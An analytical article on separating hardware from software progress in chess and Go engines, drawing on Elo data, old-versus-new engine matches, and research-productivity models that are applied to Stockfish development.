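If every doubling of compute adds 100 points and computers double in speed every two years, ratings would rise by 50 points a year even without better software. If a doubling adds only 50 points, hardware accounts for 25 of those 50 points a year and software for the rest. Both explanations fit the ratings equally well, and only experiments that run old and new engines on the same machine can distinguish them.

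The 2008 jump shows the same problem on a small scale. Katja Grace noticed that it coincided exactly with the switch to a new test computer, which suggested a hardware effect, but also with the arrival of Deep Rybka 3 at the top of the list. Two other rating lists jumped at about the same time without changing their hardware, so Rybka must have caused part of the jump. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points when the hardware changed, which is roughly how much larger the Swedish jump was than the others. Her conclusion that software and hardware each produced a large jump seems right.

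Ratings on individual dates also show a slowdown around that year, which a straight line through 34 years of data hides. The top rating rose 336 points in a little over two years, from 2902 in June 2006 to 3238 in September 2008. It then took almost 12 years to rise another 320 points, reaching 3558 in July 2020. That is about 27 points a year, even though the association had moved to faster machines again in the meantime.

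### What a doubling of speed is worth

Ken Thompson (Belle's designer, not the Neil Thompson who wrote about computing power and textbook algorithms) tried to measure directly how much compute adds to playing strength. He played Belle against copies of itself that had the same evaluation function and differed only in how many plies they searched, so any difference in strength had to come from depth.

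*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviews the early studies. In the first experiment, versions searching three to eight plies deep played 20 games against each neighbouring depth, and an extra ply added 246 rating points on average. In the second, every version from four to nine plies played 20 games against every other, and an extra ply added 217 points on average.

These results support a rule of thumb that the computer scientist Monroe Newborn had already suggested: doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. Each additional ply made Belle search about 5.5 times as many positions, and 5.5 is about 2.46 doublings, so the rule predicts

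100 × log₂(5.5) ≈ 246 points per ply

Ken Thompson later recalled the same figure of 100 points per doubling, but thought it described the steep part of a curve that must eventually flatten. In the second experiment, the gains already seemed to shrink above a rating of about 2000.

Twenty games are far too few to measure the gain from searching one ply deeper. In one of Belle's matches, the five-ply version scored 14½ out of 20 against the four-ply version, equivalent to a lead of 168 rating points. Heinz's formula for the margin of error gives a 95% range of about 20 to 430 points. Heinz concluded that none of the published experiments could reliably measure the gain from depth, and that each match would need at least 1,000 games.

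He then ran such an experiment with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, playing 14,650 games between versions that searched one ply apart.

| Depths compared | Games won by deeper version | Games drawn | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 plies | 54.8% | 35.5% | 169 |
| 9 and 8 plies | 43.7% | 45.3% | 118 |
| 12 and 11 plies | 35.7% | 52.4% | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply fell by half, and this time there were enough games to show with 95% confidence that the decline was real. Part of the decline comes from the growing number of draws, which pull any score towards 50%. Without the draws, the deeper version's lead falls from about 300 points to about 190, or a little over a third. So extra depth was becoming less useful, but the Elo scale made the decline look steeper. Heinz fixed the depth rather than the time, so the result measures points per ply, not points per doubling of compute.

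Deep Blue offers a rough test of the 100-point rule over a longer range. It searched 1,250 times as many positions per second as Belle, which is just over ten doublings, so the rule would put it about 1,030 points above Belle's 2250, near 3280. Its narrow win over Kasparov suggests a rating closer to 2850. According to Thompson and colleagues, Deep Blue's team had planned on only 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling, which gives about 2870. One match is thin evidence, but it clearly fits the 60-point figure better.

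### Compute and performance in five fields

Thompson and colleagues approached the question from the other direction. Instead of changing one program's compute, they collected ratings and search speeds for many programs from 1957 to 2019 and estimated a production function, which is an economist's term for the relation between what goes into a process and what comes out. For chess, with compute C in positions per second, their fitted line is

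Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(C)

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore goes with 242 more rating points. A gain of 484 points takes 100 times as much compute, and a gain of 726 points takes 1,000 times as much. Because rating rises with the logarithm of compute, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in playing strength.

They found the same pattern in four other fields.

| Field | Improvement with ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains |
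|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil drilling by BP | success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

The quality of the evidence varies widely. The protein result is based on only five systems, because Thompson and colleagues checked roughly 200 papers and found almost none with enough information about compute. For oil, they had meant to study four companies but kept only BP, and they first removed the general trend over time. Weather forecasting has the best data, though the share falls to 73% for forecasts seven days ahead.

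The percentage in the last column measures only how closely performance follows compute. Thompson and colleagues suggest reading it as the share of progress that came from hardware, which in chess would leave 12% for software. But in chess, compute, performance and the quality of the programs all rose for 60 years, so performance could follow compute closely even if better programs caused much of the improvement.

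A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose compute doubles every two years, each doubling adds 40 points, and better software adds another 20 points every year. Hardware and software then contribute equally, and ratings rise by 40 points a year. Because compute grows just as steadily, a line relating ratings to doublings of compute alone fits perfectly, "explaining" 100% of the variation. Its slope is 80 points per doubling, which wrongly attributes all of the improvement to hardware and none to software.

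Thompson and colleagues answer a related objection, that the correlation might not be causal. They point out that engineers test the effect directly, for example by giving a forecasting program two hours instead of one, and that organisations would hardly spend hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that did not help. Both points are good evidence that compute improves results, but they don't show how much of the past improvement came from compute. In their conclusion, they write that their estimates implicitly include "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which is a more careful description than the 88-to-12 split.

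They also ran a stricter check that relates changes in rating to changes in compute, since two quantities can appear related merely because both rise over time. In chess, the estimate dropped from 242 points to 93, and changes in compute explained only 3% of the changes in rating. This means the chess figure depends heavily on the shared upward trend. The check doesn't refute the original estimate, however, because its data scatter by almost 1,800 points around the fit.

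| Estimate for chess | Elo per doubling | Elo per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| TechMate against itself, 1988 | 156 | 518 |
| Zugzwang against itself, 1994 | 109 | 362 |
| Newborn's and Ken Thompson's rule | 100 | 332 |
| Thompson and colleagues, main estimate | 73 | 242 |
| Deep Blue team's planning figure | 60 | 200 |
| Thompson and colleagues, stricter check | 28 | 93 |

The main estimate is lower than the self-play results, even though it includes software improvements that happened alongside the growth in compute, which should raise it. The most likely reasons are that the self-play experiments used weaker programs, which had more to gain from extra compute, and that matches between versions of one program exaggerate differences in strength.

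The fitted line also fails for Stockfish. It predicts a rating of about 2460, below grandmaster level, for an engine searching 500,000 positions per second. By July 2021, Thompson and colleagues were giving Stockfish a rating of 3547, although on different hardware. The choice of rating list can't explain a gap of about a thousand points. The line describes the typical combination of program and machine in each period, so it can't be used to predict how compute alone would change one engine's rating.

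### Go improved in jumps

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. After each side has moved once, there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess, so a search that tries every move is impractical. Scoring a position is also harder than in chess, because the stones are all alike and their value depends on the whole pattern around them.

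Progress in Go was slow for decades after Albert Zobrist's first program in 1970. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from a position and spends more of them on the moves that have been winning. The results of these games replace a handwritten evaluation. Programs soon reached the level of a strong amateur on a small 9 × 9 board. DeepMind's AlphaGo then combined tree search with neural networks and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached a rating of 5135, while the best human player is rated about 3800.

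Go ratings have risen by an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s, but in 2005 that average would not have been useful for predicting the next decade. Because compute grew much more evenly, roughly doubling every year from 1990, it explains only 49% of the variation in Go ratings. A typical Go program's rating is about 400 points from the fitted line, compared with 180 in chess.

On the stricter check, however, Go does better than chess. The estimate falls only from 246 to 209 points per tenfold increase, and changes in compute explain 24% of the changes in rating. Compute clearly mattered in Go, even though better methods kept moving programs off the line. (The near match between 242 points in chess and 246 in Go is probably a coincidence. The Go ratings come from ranks and handicap stones on a separate scale, and the unit of compute is different too.)

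Thompson and colleagues do not say how much of AlphaGo's jump came from compute, and it can't be reliably worked out from their data. They estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, but Deep Blue was a chess machine from 19 years earlier, and they give no such comparison with the Go programs AlphaGo overtook. The 7,500 figure is also a guess, based on counting each modern chip as 16 of IBM's processors, and the true number could be much larger.

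On the fitted line, a jump of 1,000 points takes about 12,000 times as much compute, or between 13 and 14 years of growth at the usual rate. Compute alone would probably have had to grow even more, because the line is fitted partly to programs with better methods. AlphaGo certainly had an unusual amount of hardware, since the cost of the computers used for Go peaked in 2016. It had also peaked in 2008, when the developers of MoGo ran Monte Carlo tree search on supercomputers. A new method that makes good use of extra compute gives people a reason to buy more of it, so methods and compute tend to jump together. Some of AlphaGo's gain therefore came from compute, but there is no good basis for estimating the percentage.

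### Why ratings drift apart

All of these trends rely on Elo points meaning the same thing from one decade to the next, but ratings only compare players within a pool, and the pools have changed. The chess data of Thompson and colleagues come from games against people until 2006 and from games between programs afterwards. The Swedish association last matched its scale to human ratings in 2000. Pohl has stopped tying his scale to human ratings because engines no longer have realistic ones, and he calls his units "Celo", for computer Elo. He fixed the scale by assigning Stockfish 19 a rating of 3905.

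An engine's rating can differ by hundreds of points between two lists from the same group. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) reports results for two variants of chess that shuffle the starting positions of the pieces. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points on one list and 3829 on the other. The gaps between engines also vary. Reckless is eight points ahead of Stockfish on the first list and seven behind on the second, though both gaps are close to the margin of error.

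Testing an engine against its own older versions can also exaggerate its improvement. Two versions of one program tend to evaluate positions similarly, so a small improvement can decide more games than it would against an unrelated opponent. Heinz considered the size of this effect an open question in 2000. It matters for current ratings because 12 of the 14 entries on Pohl's list are versions of Stockfish, and all the others played only Stockfish 19.

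Stockfish 18 is rated 64 points above Stockfish 16 on that list. Computer Chess Index (2026), which tests engines on a single older processor, puts the gap at 38, 20 or 44 points, depending on the time limit. Self-play may account for some of the difference, but Pohl also uses special openings, and the two effects are hard to separate.

He uses those openings because of draws. If a share d of the games ends in a draw, then even an engine that never loses can't lead its opponent by more than

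400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

points. With 63% draws, the limit is about 135 points. With 90% draws it is 35, however much better the stronger engine may be at finding moves. The best engines draw most of their games from normal starting positions, so ratings at the top bunch together as play improves.

More thinking time has a similar effect. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 12, the version that introduced NNUE, was 168 points stronger than Stockfish 11 in games with eight seconds per side, but only 90 points stronger with almost two and a half minutes per side. An analyst who used the fast games would report nearly twice as much progress from the same software change as one who used the slow games.

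Pohl starts his games from positions that give White a clear advantage. An engine then gains rating by winning more often as White and holding more draws as Black. Of the 39,000 games behind his December list, White won 14,231 and Black won 41. These positions spread the ratings out again, though 63% of the games still end in draws. But they also make the size of an improvement depend on how large an advantage Pohl gives White, so 30 points on this list can't be added to 30 points that Belle or Rybka gained from ordinary positions.

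## Separating software from hardware in chess

A rating list alone can't separate the effect of better programs from that of faster computers, so researchers need to run engines from one period on computers from another. In July 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment of this kind. Most of the results so far come from hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong who had already run part of the experiment a year earlier.

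### Two matches for three causes

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) attributes progress to better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The third cause arises because programmers tune an engine for the machines they have. A search method that helps only after an engine has searched a million positions per move would have been useless to a programmer in 1990, and it makes engines stronger today partly because computers can now search that many.

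He proposed two matches to measure this. The first runs the old engine on the hardware of its own time and reduces the new engine's compute until the two are equally strong. This measures improvement at the task the old engine was designed for. The second runs the new engine on new hardware and increases the old engine's compute until it catches up. This result also includes adaptation, because the old engine has to use far more compute than its programmers planned for.

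The two matches can produce very different estimates of software progress for the same pair of engines. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware to win, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. The compute-equivalent gain is 100-fold in the first match and 10,000-fold in the second. If the engines were 26 years apart, the doubling time would be 3.9 years in the first case and 2.0 years in the second. He expected the usual measures of software progress to fall in between, depending on the hardware the tester used.

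Christiano suggested comparing the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship with a recent tournament-winning version of Stockfish. He noted that a match on old hardware would understate what software can do, because programmers have mostly stopped working on engines for such slow machines. He also wanted testers to limit memory to what the old computer had, and to leave out any stored chess knowledge that would have taken too much compute to produce at the time.

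### A modern engine at 1990s speeds

The earlier experiment used Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016 and has a handwritten scoring formula. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke made the engine play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older engines, simulating slower computers by limiting how many positions it searched per move. Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850, about Kasparov's level, when it was slowed to the equivalent of a 100 MHz 486 processor, a home computer chip from 1994. IBM had needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997.

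Hardware can be good enough for a task before the software is. In chess, hippke estimated this gap at a little over ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the experiment and reported the ratings at each speed, some of which are shown below.

| Positions per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Points lost if compute halves |
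|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 14 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 35 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 53 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 335 |

The first six halvings of compute, from 17.5 million positions to 273,000, cost Stockfish 272 points. The next six cost 1,127.

In this version, hippke compared machines by how fast they run Stockfish instead of by a general measure of processor speed. This moved the date at which Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Home computers running the engines of their own time reached that level in about 2006, so the gap shrank to about ten years at most.

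The later date looks too cautious. By interpolation from the ratings in the full list, Stockfish 8 needs to search about 83,000 positions per move to reach 2850. The ratings are based on 22.5 seconds per move, so this requires 3,700 positions per second. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, hammerklavier reports that a 75 MHz Pentium runs Stockfish 6 at 6,200 to 7,400 positions per second, and hippke lists that chip under 1995. At the classical tournament pace of three minutes per move, 460 positions per second would be enough, and a 33 MHz 486 managed about 1,000. The main uncertainties are that Stockfish 8 may run more slowly than Stockfish 6 on such machines, and that 2850 on an engine list may not equal a human rating of 2850.

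### Old engines on modern computers

For the other half of Christiano's design, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) first compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, the speed of good desktop processors running Stockfish rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions per second.

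Software therefore provided five doublings and hardware three, so software accounts for 63% of the progress measured in compute. Software's share of the gain in rating points is less certain. The eightfold increase in compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the versions on a list that includes many other engines, but only 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests, where the versions play each other. On this basis, hippke credited software with 50 to 70% of the gain. Before the experiment, hippke had guessed 70%, assuming that compute had grown about 400-fold in eight years.

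Fritz versions from the 1990s don't work with the software that now runs engine matches. To test an older engine, hippke instead chose Rebel, one of the strongest programs of the 1980s and 1990s, whose author had converted it to work with that software. Rebel 6 had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium from 1994. On a modern machine, it lost all 1,000 games of an overnight run against Stockfish 14.

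When one side loses every game, the result shows only that it is much weaker. On a rented server, hippke ran 1,911 more games, this time against Stockfish 13, and Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest. By the rating formula, that score implies a deficit of about 930 points, and hippke's software reported 941, with a margin of error of 63. Stockfish 13 is rated 3630 at a comparable setting, which puts Rebel on modern hardware at 2689, only 274 points higher than on the old Pentium.

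To find the compute-equivalent gain, hippke slowed Stockfish down until the two engines were equal. Stockfish 13 needed 20,000 positions per move to match Rebel with 16 million, a factor of 800. In doubling times, the two comparisons are

Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13: T = 8 / log₂(32) = 8 / 5 = 1.6 years

Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13: T = 27 / log₂(800) = 27 / 9.64 ≈ 2.8 years

The factor of 800 comes from weakening the new engine. Christiano's second match requires strengthening Rebel until it matches Stockfish 13 at full speed, which nobody has done. Rebel would have to gain 941 points. At 70 points per doubling of compute, a common rule of thumb among engine testers, that would take about 13.4 doublings, or 11,000 times the compute. At 36 points per doubling, as hippke's figures for the modern machine imply, it would take about 70 million times the compute. The doubling time of software progress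 would be 2.0 years in the first case and 1.0 in the second.

### Who gets the credit depends on the order

The rating rose by 1,215 points between Rebel on the old Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the modern machine. Changing the hardware first adds 274 points, and then changing the software adds 941. With the changes made in that order, software accounts for 77% of the gain and hardware for 23%.

Changing the software first requires a rating for a modern engine on the old machine, which can be roughly estimated from the ratings for Stockfish 8. The 90,000 positions per move that hippke allows for the Pentium correspond to a rating of about 2870. A Pentium 75 running at 6,200 positions per second for 22.5 seconds would reach about 2980. A range of 2850 to 3000 covers both estimates.

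| | 1994 Pentium | Modern machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Modern Stockfish | 2850 to 3000 (version 8) | 3630 (version 13) |

If software is counted first, it adds 435 to 585 points, or 36 to 48% of the total, and hardware adds the other 52 to 64%. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines two versions of Stockfish, and part of the gain in the bottom row comes from improvements between versions 8 and 13.

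Both orders correctly describe a sequence of changes, but they give different results because the same hardware adds 274 points to Rebel's rating and 630 to 780 to Stockfish's. The results for the SAT solvers in the time-leap experiment also depended on the order, though less. Real progress followed neither order, because programmers and chip designers improved their products at the same time for decades.

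Reporting the joint part separately is more informative. Hardware alone adds 274 points, and software alone adds 435 to 585. The remaining 356 to 506 points, or 29 to 42% of the total, appear only when both change. This remainder is roughly Christiano's third cause, adaptation to bigger computers. Splitting it equally would give software 57 to 63% of the total, but an equal split is a convention that no experiment can confirm.

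Hardware's share of the progress also depends on the length of the period. According to hippke, hardware explains about 50% of the progress over 10 years but only about 22% over 25 years. Each further doubling of compute helps an old engine less, so hardware alone closes a smaller share of the gap between an old engine and a newer one as the years between them increase. For this reason hippke rejected a single fixed percentage.

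### The same rating gain can mean very different amounts of compute

These differences arise largely because extra compute improves play less as the total grows. A 2021 study on a website devoted to Rebel, *time odds matches*, measured this decline for eleven engines by having each play a copy of itself that had twice as much time, for a total of 35,750 games.

| Engine | Approximate rating | Gain from 1 to 2 seconds per move | Gain from 8 to 16 seconds per move | Draws at 8 against 16 seconds |
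|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 112 | 44% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 64 | 69% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 54 | 76% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 24 | 89% |

Extra time helps less when an engine already has plenty of it, and it helps strong engines less than weak ones. Draws make this decline in benefit look steeper, as they did in Heinz's experiment. In the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, the engine tester Adam Hair found that the decline was much smaller without draws.

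Based on the rating gains measured when time increased from 8 to 16 seconds, a 100-point improvement is equivalent to 1.9 times the compute for Fruit, 3.6 times for Stockfish 11 and 18 times for Stockfish 14. A steady gain of 100 points every two years would therefore look like accelerating progress when converted to compute.

The measured gain between two recent Stockfish versions depends on the length of the games. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, compares version 14 from 2021 with version 17 from 2024. In games of about ten seconds per side, version 14 needs about six times as much time to match version 17. In games of about a minute, it needs about 16 times as much. The factor of 16 is an extrapolation, because the longest matches gave version 14 only eight times as much time, and version 17 still won them. The Stockfish team advertised analysis "at least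 6 times faster" when it released version 17.

| Engines compared | Period | Compute-equivalent gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | 1994–2021 | 800-fold | 2.8 years |
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | 2013–2021 | 32-fold | 1.6 years |
| Stockfish 14 and 17, 10-second games | 2021–2024 | 6-fold | 1.2 years |
| Stockfish 14 and 17, one-minute games | 2021–2024 | 16-fold | 0.8 years |

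The shorter doubling times near the bottom don't prove that progress has sped up. The last two rows cover the same software over the same years, yet their rates differ by half. The comparisons were also made at different levels of play. Rebel played a Stockfish searching only 20,000 positions per move. At that level, each halving of compute lowers Stockfish's rating by hundreds of points, so a large lead disappears after relatively few halvings and the compute-equivalent gain looks small. Stockfish 3 and 13 played each other at high speeds, where each doubling adds much less, so the same lead corresponds to far more compute.

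Newer engines benefit more from large amounts of compute partly because they skip more of the search tree, and the saving multiplies with every extra ply. In a search from the starting position, Stockfish 10 examines about seven times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 20, 21 times as many to reach 30, and 338 times as many to reach 49. These ratios exaggerate the gain in strength, because a version that skips more moves searches less thoroughly at the same nominal depth. They still show how a better search method can add little strength on a slow machine but a lot on a fast one.

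A match from 2026 suggests that the high recent rate has continued. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, a forum user gave Houdini 6.03, a leading engine from 2017, 100 times as much thinking time as Stockfish 18. Houdini had 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move, and Stockfish had nine seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. Stockfish still won by 65½ to 34½, and a hundred games are enough to show that it was ahead. The compute-equivalent gain over roughly eight years was therefore more than 100-fold, and the doubling time was less than about 1.3 years. However, the match did not test how Houdini would do against a Stockfish with more time.

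Compute-equivalent gains have a clear advantage over ratings because they depend much less on the choice of openings. In the one-minute games with equal time, Stockfish 17 led version 14 by 164 points from openings that favour one side but only 72 from balanced ones. Version 14 needed nearly the same amount of time to match version 17 in both cases.

### What counts as the same amount of compute

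The time needed to examine a position can differ even between two settings of the same engine. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* compared Stockfish 13 using its neural network with Stockfish 13 using its handwritten evaluation formula, at limits from one to 256 million positions per move. Below about 800 positions, the formula matched and sometimes beat the network. At the highest limits, the network needed a sixteenth as many positions to reach the same strength. Because the formula runs about twice as fast, the network needed roughly an eighth of the time.

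Counting processor threads can mislead even more. A contributor to *Stockfish One Thread Challenge* (2021) reported that Stockfish with its network on one thread was playing evenly against the version without a network on 250 threads. That suggests a 250-fold gain, but another contributor guessed that 250 threads on that machine were worth only about four doublings of speed, which would make the gain 16-fold.

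This problem affects the 800-fold figure for Rebel less. By hippke's conversion, 16 million positions take 21 seconds and 20,000 take 0.026 seconds on the same laptop, so the figure is effectively a ratio of thinking times. It would still be different on an old computer if one engine slowed down more than the other.

That is likely, because hippke imitated old computers by giving Stockfish fewer positions to search, which assumes that an old chip slows every part of the program equally. Hammerklavier spent more than two years trying to run Stockfish on processors older than the Pentium II and succeeded only with version 6. Neural engines do particularly badly on such machines. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, would reach about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 would need only half as much compute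 for the same rating. A large network might not fit into an old computer's memory. But nobody has optimised a modern engine for a 486, and hippke thought doing so might make it a few times faster.

Memory probably matters less for classical engines. They store positions they have already examined to avoid searching them again. Both engines in the Rebel match had 128 MB for this, which was possible but uncommon on a computer of the early 1990s. According to *Useful data*, cutting this memory from 64 MB to 1 MB weakens Stockfish 15.1 by about 48 points in one-minute games, and cutting it from 256 MB to 1 MB weakens it by 95 points in four-minute games. The loss comes from this memory filling up, which happens more slowly on a slow computer. An error of a few dozen points would hardly change a total of 1,215.

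The time allowed per move is a more serious problem for the Rebel result. Rebel earned its 2415 points on the Swedish list, where engines had two hours for 40 moves, or three minutes each. In the match against Stockfish it had about two seconds. The server was roughly 200 times as fast as the old Pentium, but with so little time Rebel could search only two or three times as much per move as it had in the 1990s. (hippke gives the budget as 17.5 million positions per move, but the stated speed and time allow only about 3 million.)

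The gain of 274 points does not accurately measure the effect of 200 times more compute, and comparing two rating lists adds further error. With three minutes per move on the modern machine, both engines would play better, but Rebel would probably gain more, because extra time helps weaker engines more. The 23% share for hardware is therefore probably too low. For the estimate in the other order, Stockfish 8 would be rated about 3200 with three minutes per move on the Pentium, which would raise the share for software from 36–48% to about 65%.

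The small number of games is another weakness. hippke's data show a clear trend over the ten doublings of compute between 4,300 and 4.4 million positions, but the individual steps vary widely. Three successive halvings lowered the rating by 175, 86 and 277 points. The 14-point loss at the top comes from 100 games, so the error is about 35 to 50 points either way. The comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13 used games of 30 seconds or less. hippke assumed that the result would hold for longer games, but the later results for versions 14 and 17 suggest that the gain would be larger. A follow-up check of only ten games, with Stockfish 3 at 10 million positions per move, gave a factor of about 30.

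### Programs that contain the results of earlier computation

A modern engine also benefits from computation done before the game. The simplest example is endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. The tables for seven pieces take up 140 terabytes, and hippke estimated that they add about 50 points. The Rebel and Stockfish matches all ran without tables or opening books, so this effect does not distort them.

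Neural networks are harder to leave out, because the trained network is part of the program. Leela plays at a level above 2200, strong enough to challenge a human master, even when it examines only one position per move and so never considers the opponent's reply. Almost all of that strength comes from earlier training on games that Leela played against itself.

Stockfish has benefited from some of this computation. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the Leela project supplied billions of positions to train the network for version 14. The Stockfish team called the freedom to combine such datasets "essential for the progress made". The team trained networks in a couple of hours on graphics processors. Handwritten parts of the engine also benefit from modern hardware, because the developers test each proposed change in thousands of games. By version 16, they could run these tests on tens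 of thousands of processor cores.

A programmer in 1995 who was given the finished file might have run it on a slow computer, but could not have produced it with the machines of the time. One commenter on Christiano's proposal similarly argued that Go engines such as KataGo became strong mainly because new hardware made it practical to train large networks, while their search methods were relatively old. KataGo reaches a rating of about 2300 on an online server with a single simulated line of play per move.

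The network counts fully as software progress if the question is how much better a program will play on a given computer, because the player's machine is no faster. But Christiano wanted to learn how much researchers could improve software by their own work, and the network overstates that. He therefore preferred a version of Stockfish from before August 2020, when Stockfish added the network. The Stockfish 8 experiment meets that condition, but the comparisons with Stockfish 13 do not.

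The network's eightfold saving in time gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. That figure applies to long searches, and the saving was probably smaller in hippke's fast games. If it was eightfold there too, the network would account for three of the five doublings between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. The rest of the program would then have improved only fourfold in eight years, doubling every four years instead of every 1.6 years.

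Removing the network's whole contribution goes too far, though, because people also had to design the network. Stockfish's network recalculates only what a move affects. When developers switched off this shortcut in a 2023 version, the engine slowed from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions per second and lost about 68 points. The shortcut is an ordinary algorithmic improvement, even though producing the network took large amounts of modern computation.

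## Allowing for research effort, and asking how far chess generalises

The doubling times so far measure progress per year but not the work that went into it, so they are risky to project. A field that improves steadily because it keeps hiring will slow down when the hiring stops, and the slowdown can't be predicted from the record of improvement alone. Moore's Law is the best-documented example of steady improvement that relied on continued hiring.

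### The effort behind Moore's Law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average pay of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number grew about 7% a year from 1971 to 2014, while density kept doubling every two years. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, density's growth rate would have risen 18-fold.

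The 18-fold increase depends on whose research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues included only spending that matched the firms' share of semiconductor patents, research effort rose eightfold. For Intel and AMD alone, it rose about 350-fold, largely because Intel was tiny in 1971. Every version shows a large increase, so the steady pace of Moore's Law came from continually growing research effort.

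### A model of research and its returns

Economists often describe this pattern with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) E^λ

Here A is efficiency, which for software means how much a program achieves with a given amount of compute. The left side is the growth rate of A. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, growth slows as A rises. The exponent λ measures how well people can work in parallel. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but they partly duplicate each other's work if it is lower.

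Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use this equation to derive the returns to research effort, r. Suppose efficiency grows at a constant rate. The right side of the equation must then be constant too, so the growth of E^λ has to offset the growth of A^β exactly:

λ × (growth rate of E) = β × (growth rate of A)

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

When effort grows at a constant rate, its running total eventually grows at the same rate. So λ/β equals the r defined earlier, and each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. The table shows this for three values of r, with λ set to 1. The last column assumes that a field has had constant effort for ten years and that effort stays at that level.

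| r | Efficiency gain when cumulative effort doubles | Effort needed for efficiency to double every two years | Time for the next two doublings if effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41-fold | doubles every year | 30 years, then 120 |
| 1 | 2-fold | doubles every two years | 10 years, then 20 |
| 2 | 4-fold | doubles every four years | 4 years, then 6 |

Even with r at 2, each doubling takes longer than the last unless research effort grows. For chips, r is much higher. Bloom and colleagues estimate β for Moore's Law at only 0.2, which makes r about 5. Their estimate of β for the American economy as a whole is above 3. They argue that research productivity fell so fast in semiconductors because research effort there grew so fast.

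Yet Moore's Law would have slowed without the extra researchers. With β at 0.2, the equation implies that if effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014, and a doubling would by then have taken eight years. Density actually grew about three-million-fold over the period.

The equation also explains why r = 1 is the threshold for AI systems that improve themselves. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers a case in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, so replacing E with a constant times A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises with each improvement only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1.

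### Counting the work that goes into Stockfish

Few fields have good records of both effort and progress. Stockfish has both because volunteers develop it in public and test each proposed change on a shared system called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed per day, on the advice of a major contributor to the project. They measured progress using about 255 ratings of successive versions between 2013 and 2024, which they converted into compute-equivalent gains.

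Their best estimate of r was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 0.5 to 1.1, so r could be above or below 1. Their estimate of 0.39 for the exponent λ means that doubling the number of tests raises the pace of progress by about 31%, and their estimate of 0.48 for the exponent β means that each doubling of Stockfish's efficiency lowers the pace by about 28%.

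A simpler estimate divides Stockfish's efficiency growth, 55% a year, by the growth in the number of tests, 23% a year. This gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. The division is valid only if efficiency is growing at a steady rate, and the fitted values imply that it isn't yet. If tests kept growing at 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually slow to about 0.825 × 23%, or 19% a year. Projecting the 55% forward would assume that a rate from early in a project's life continues.

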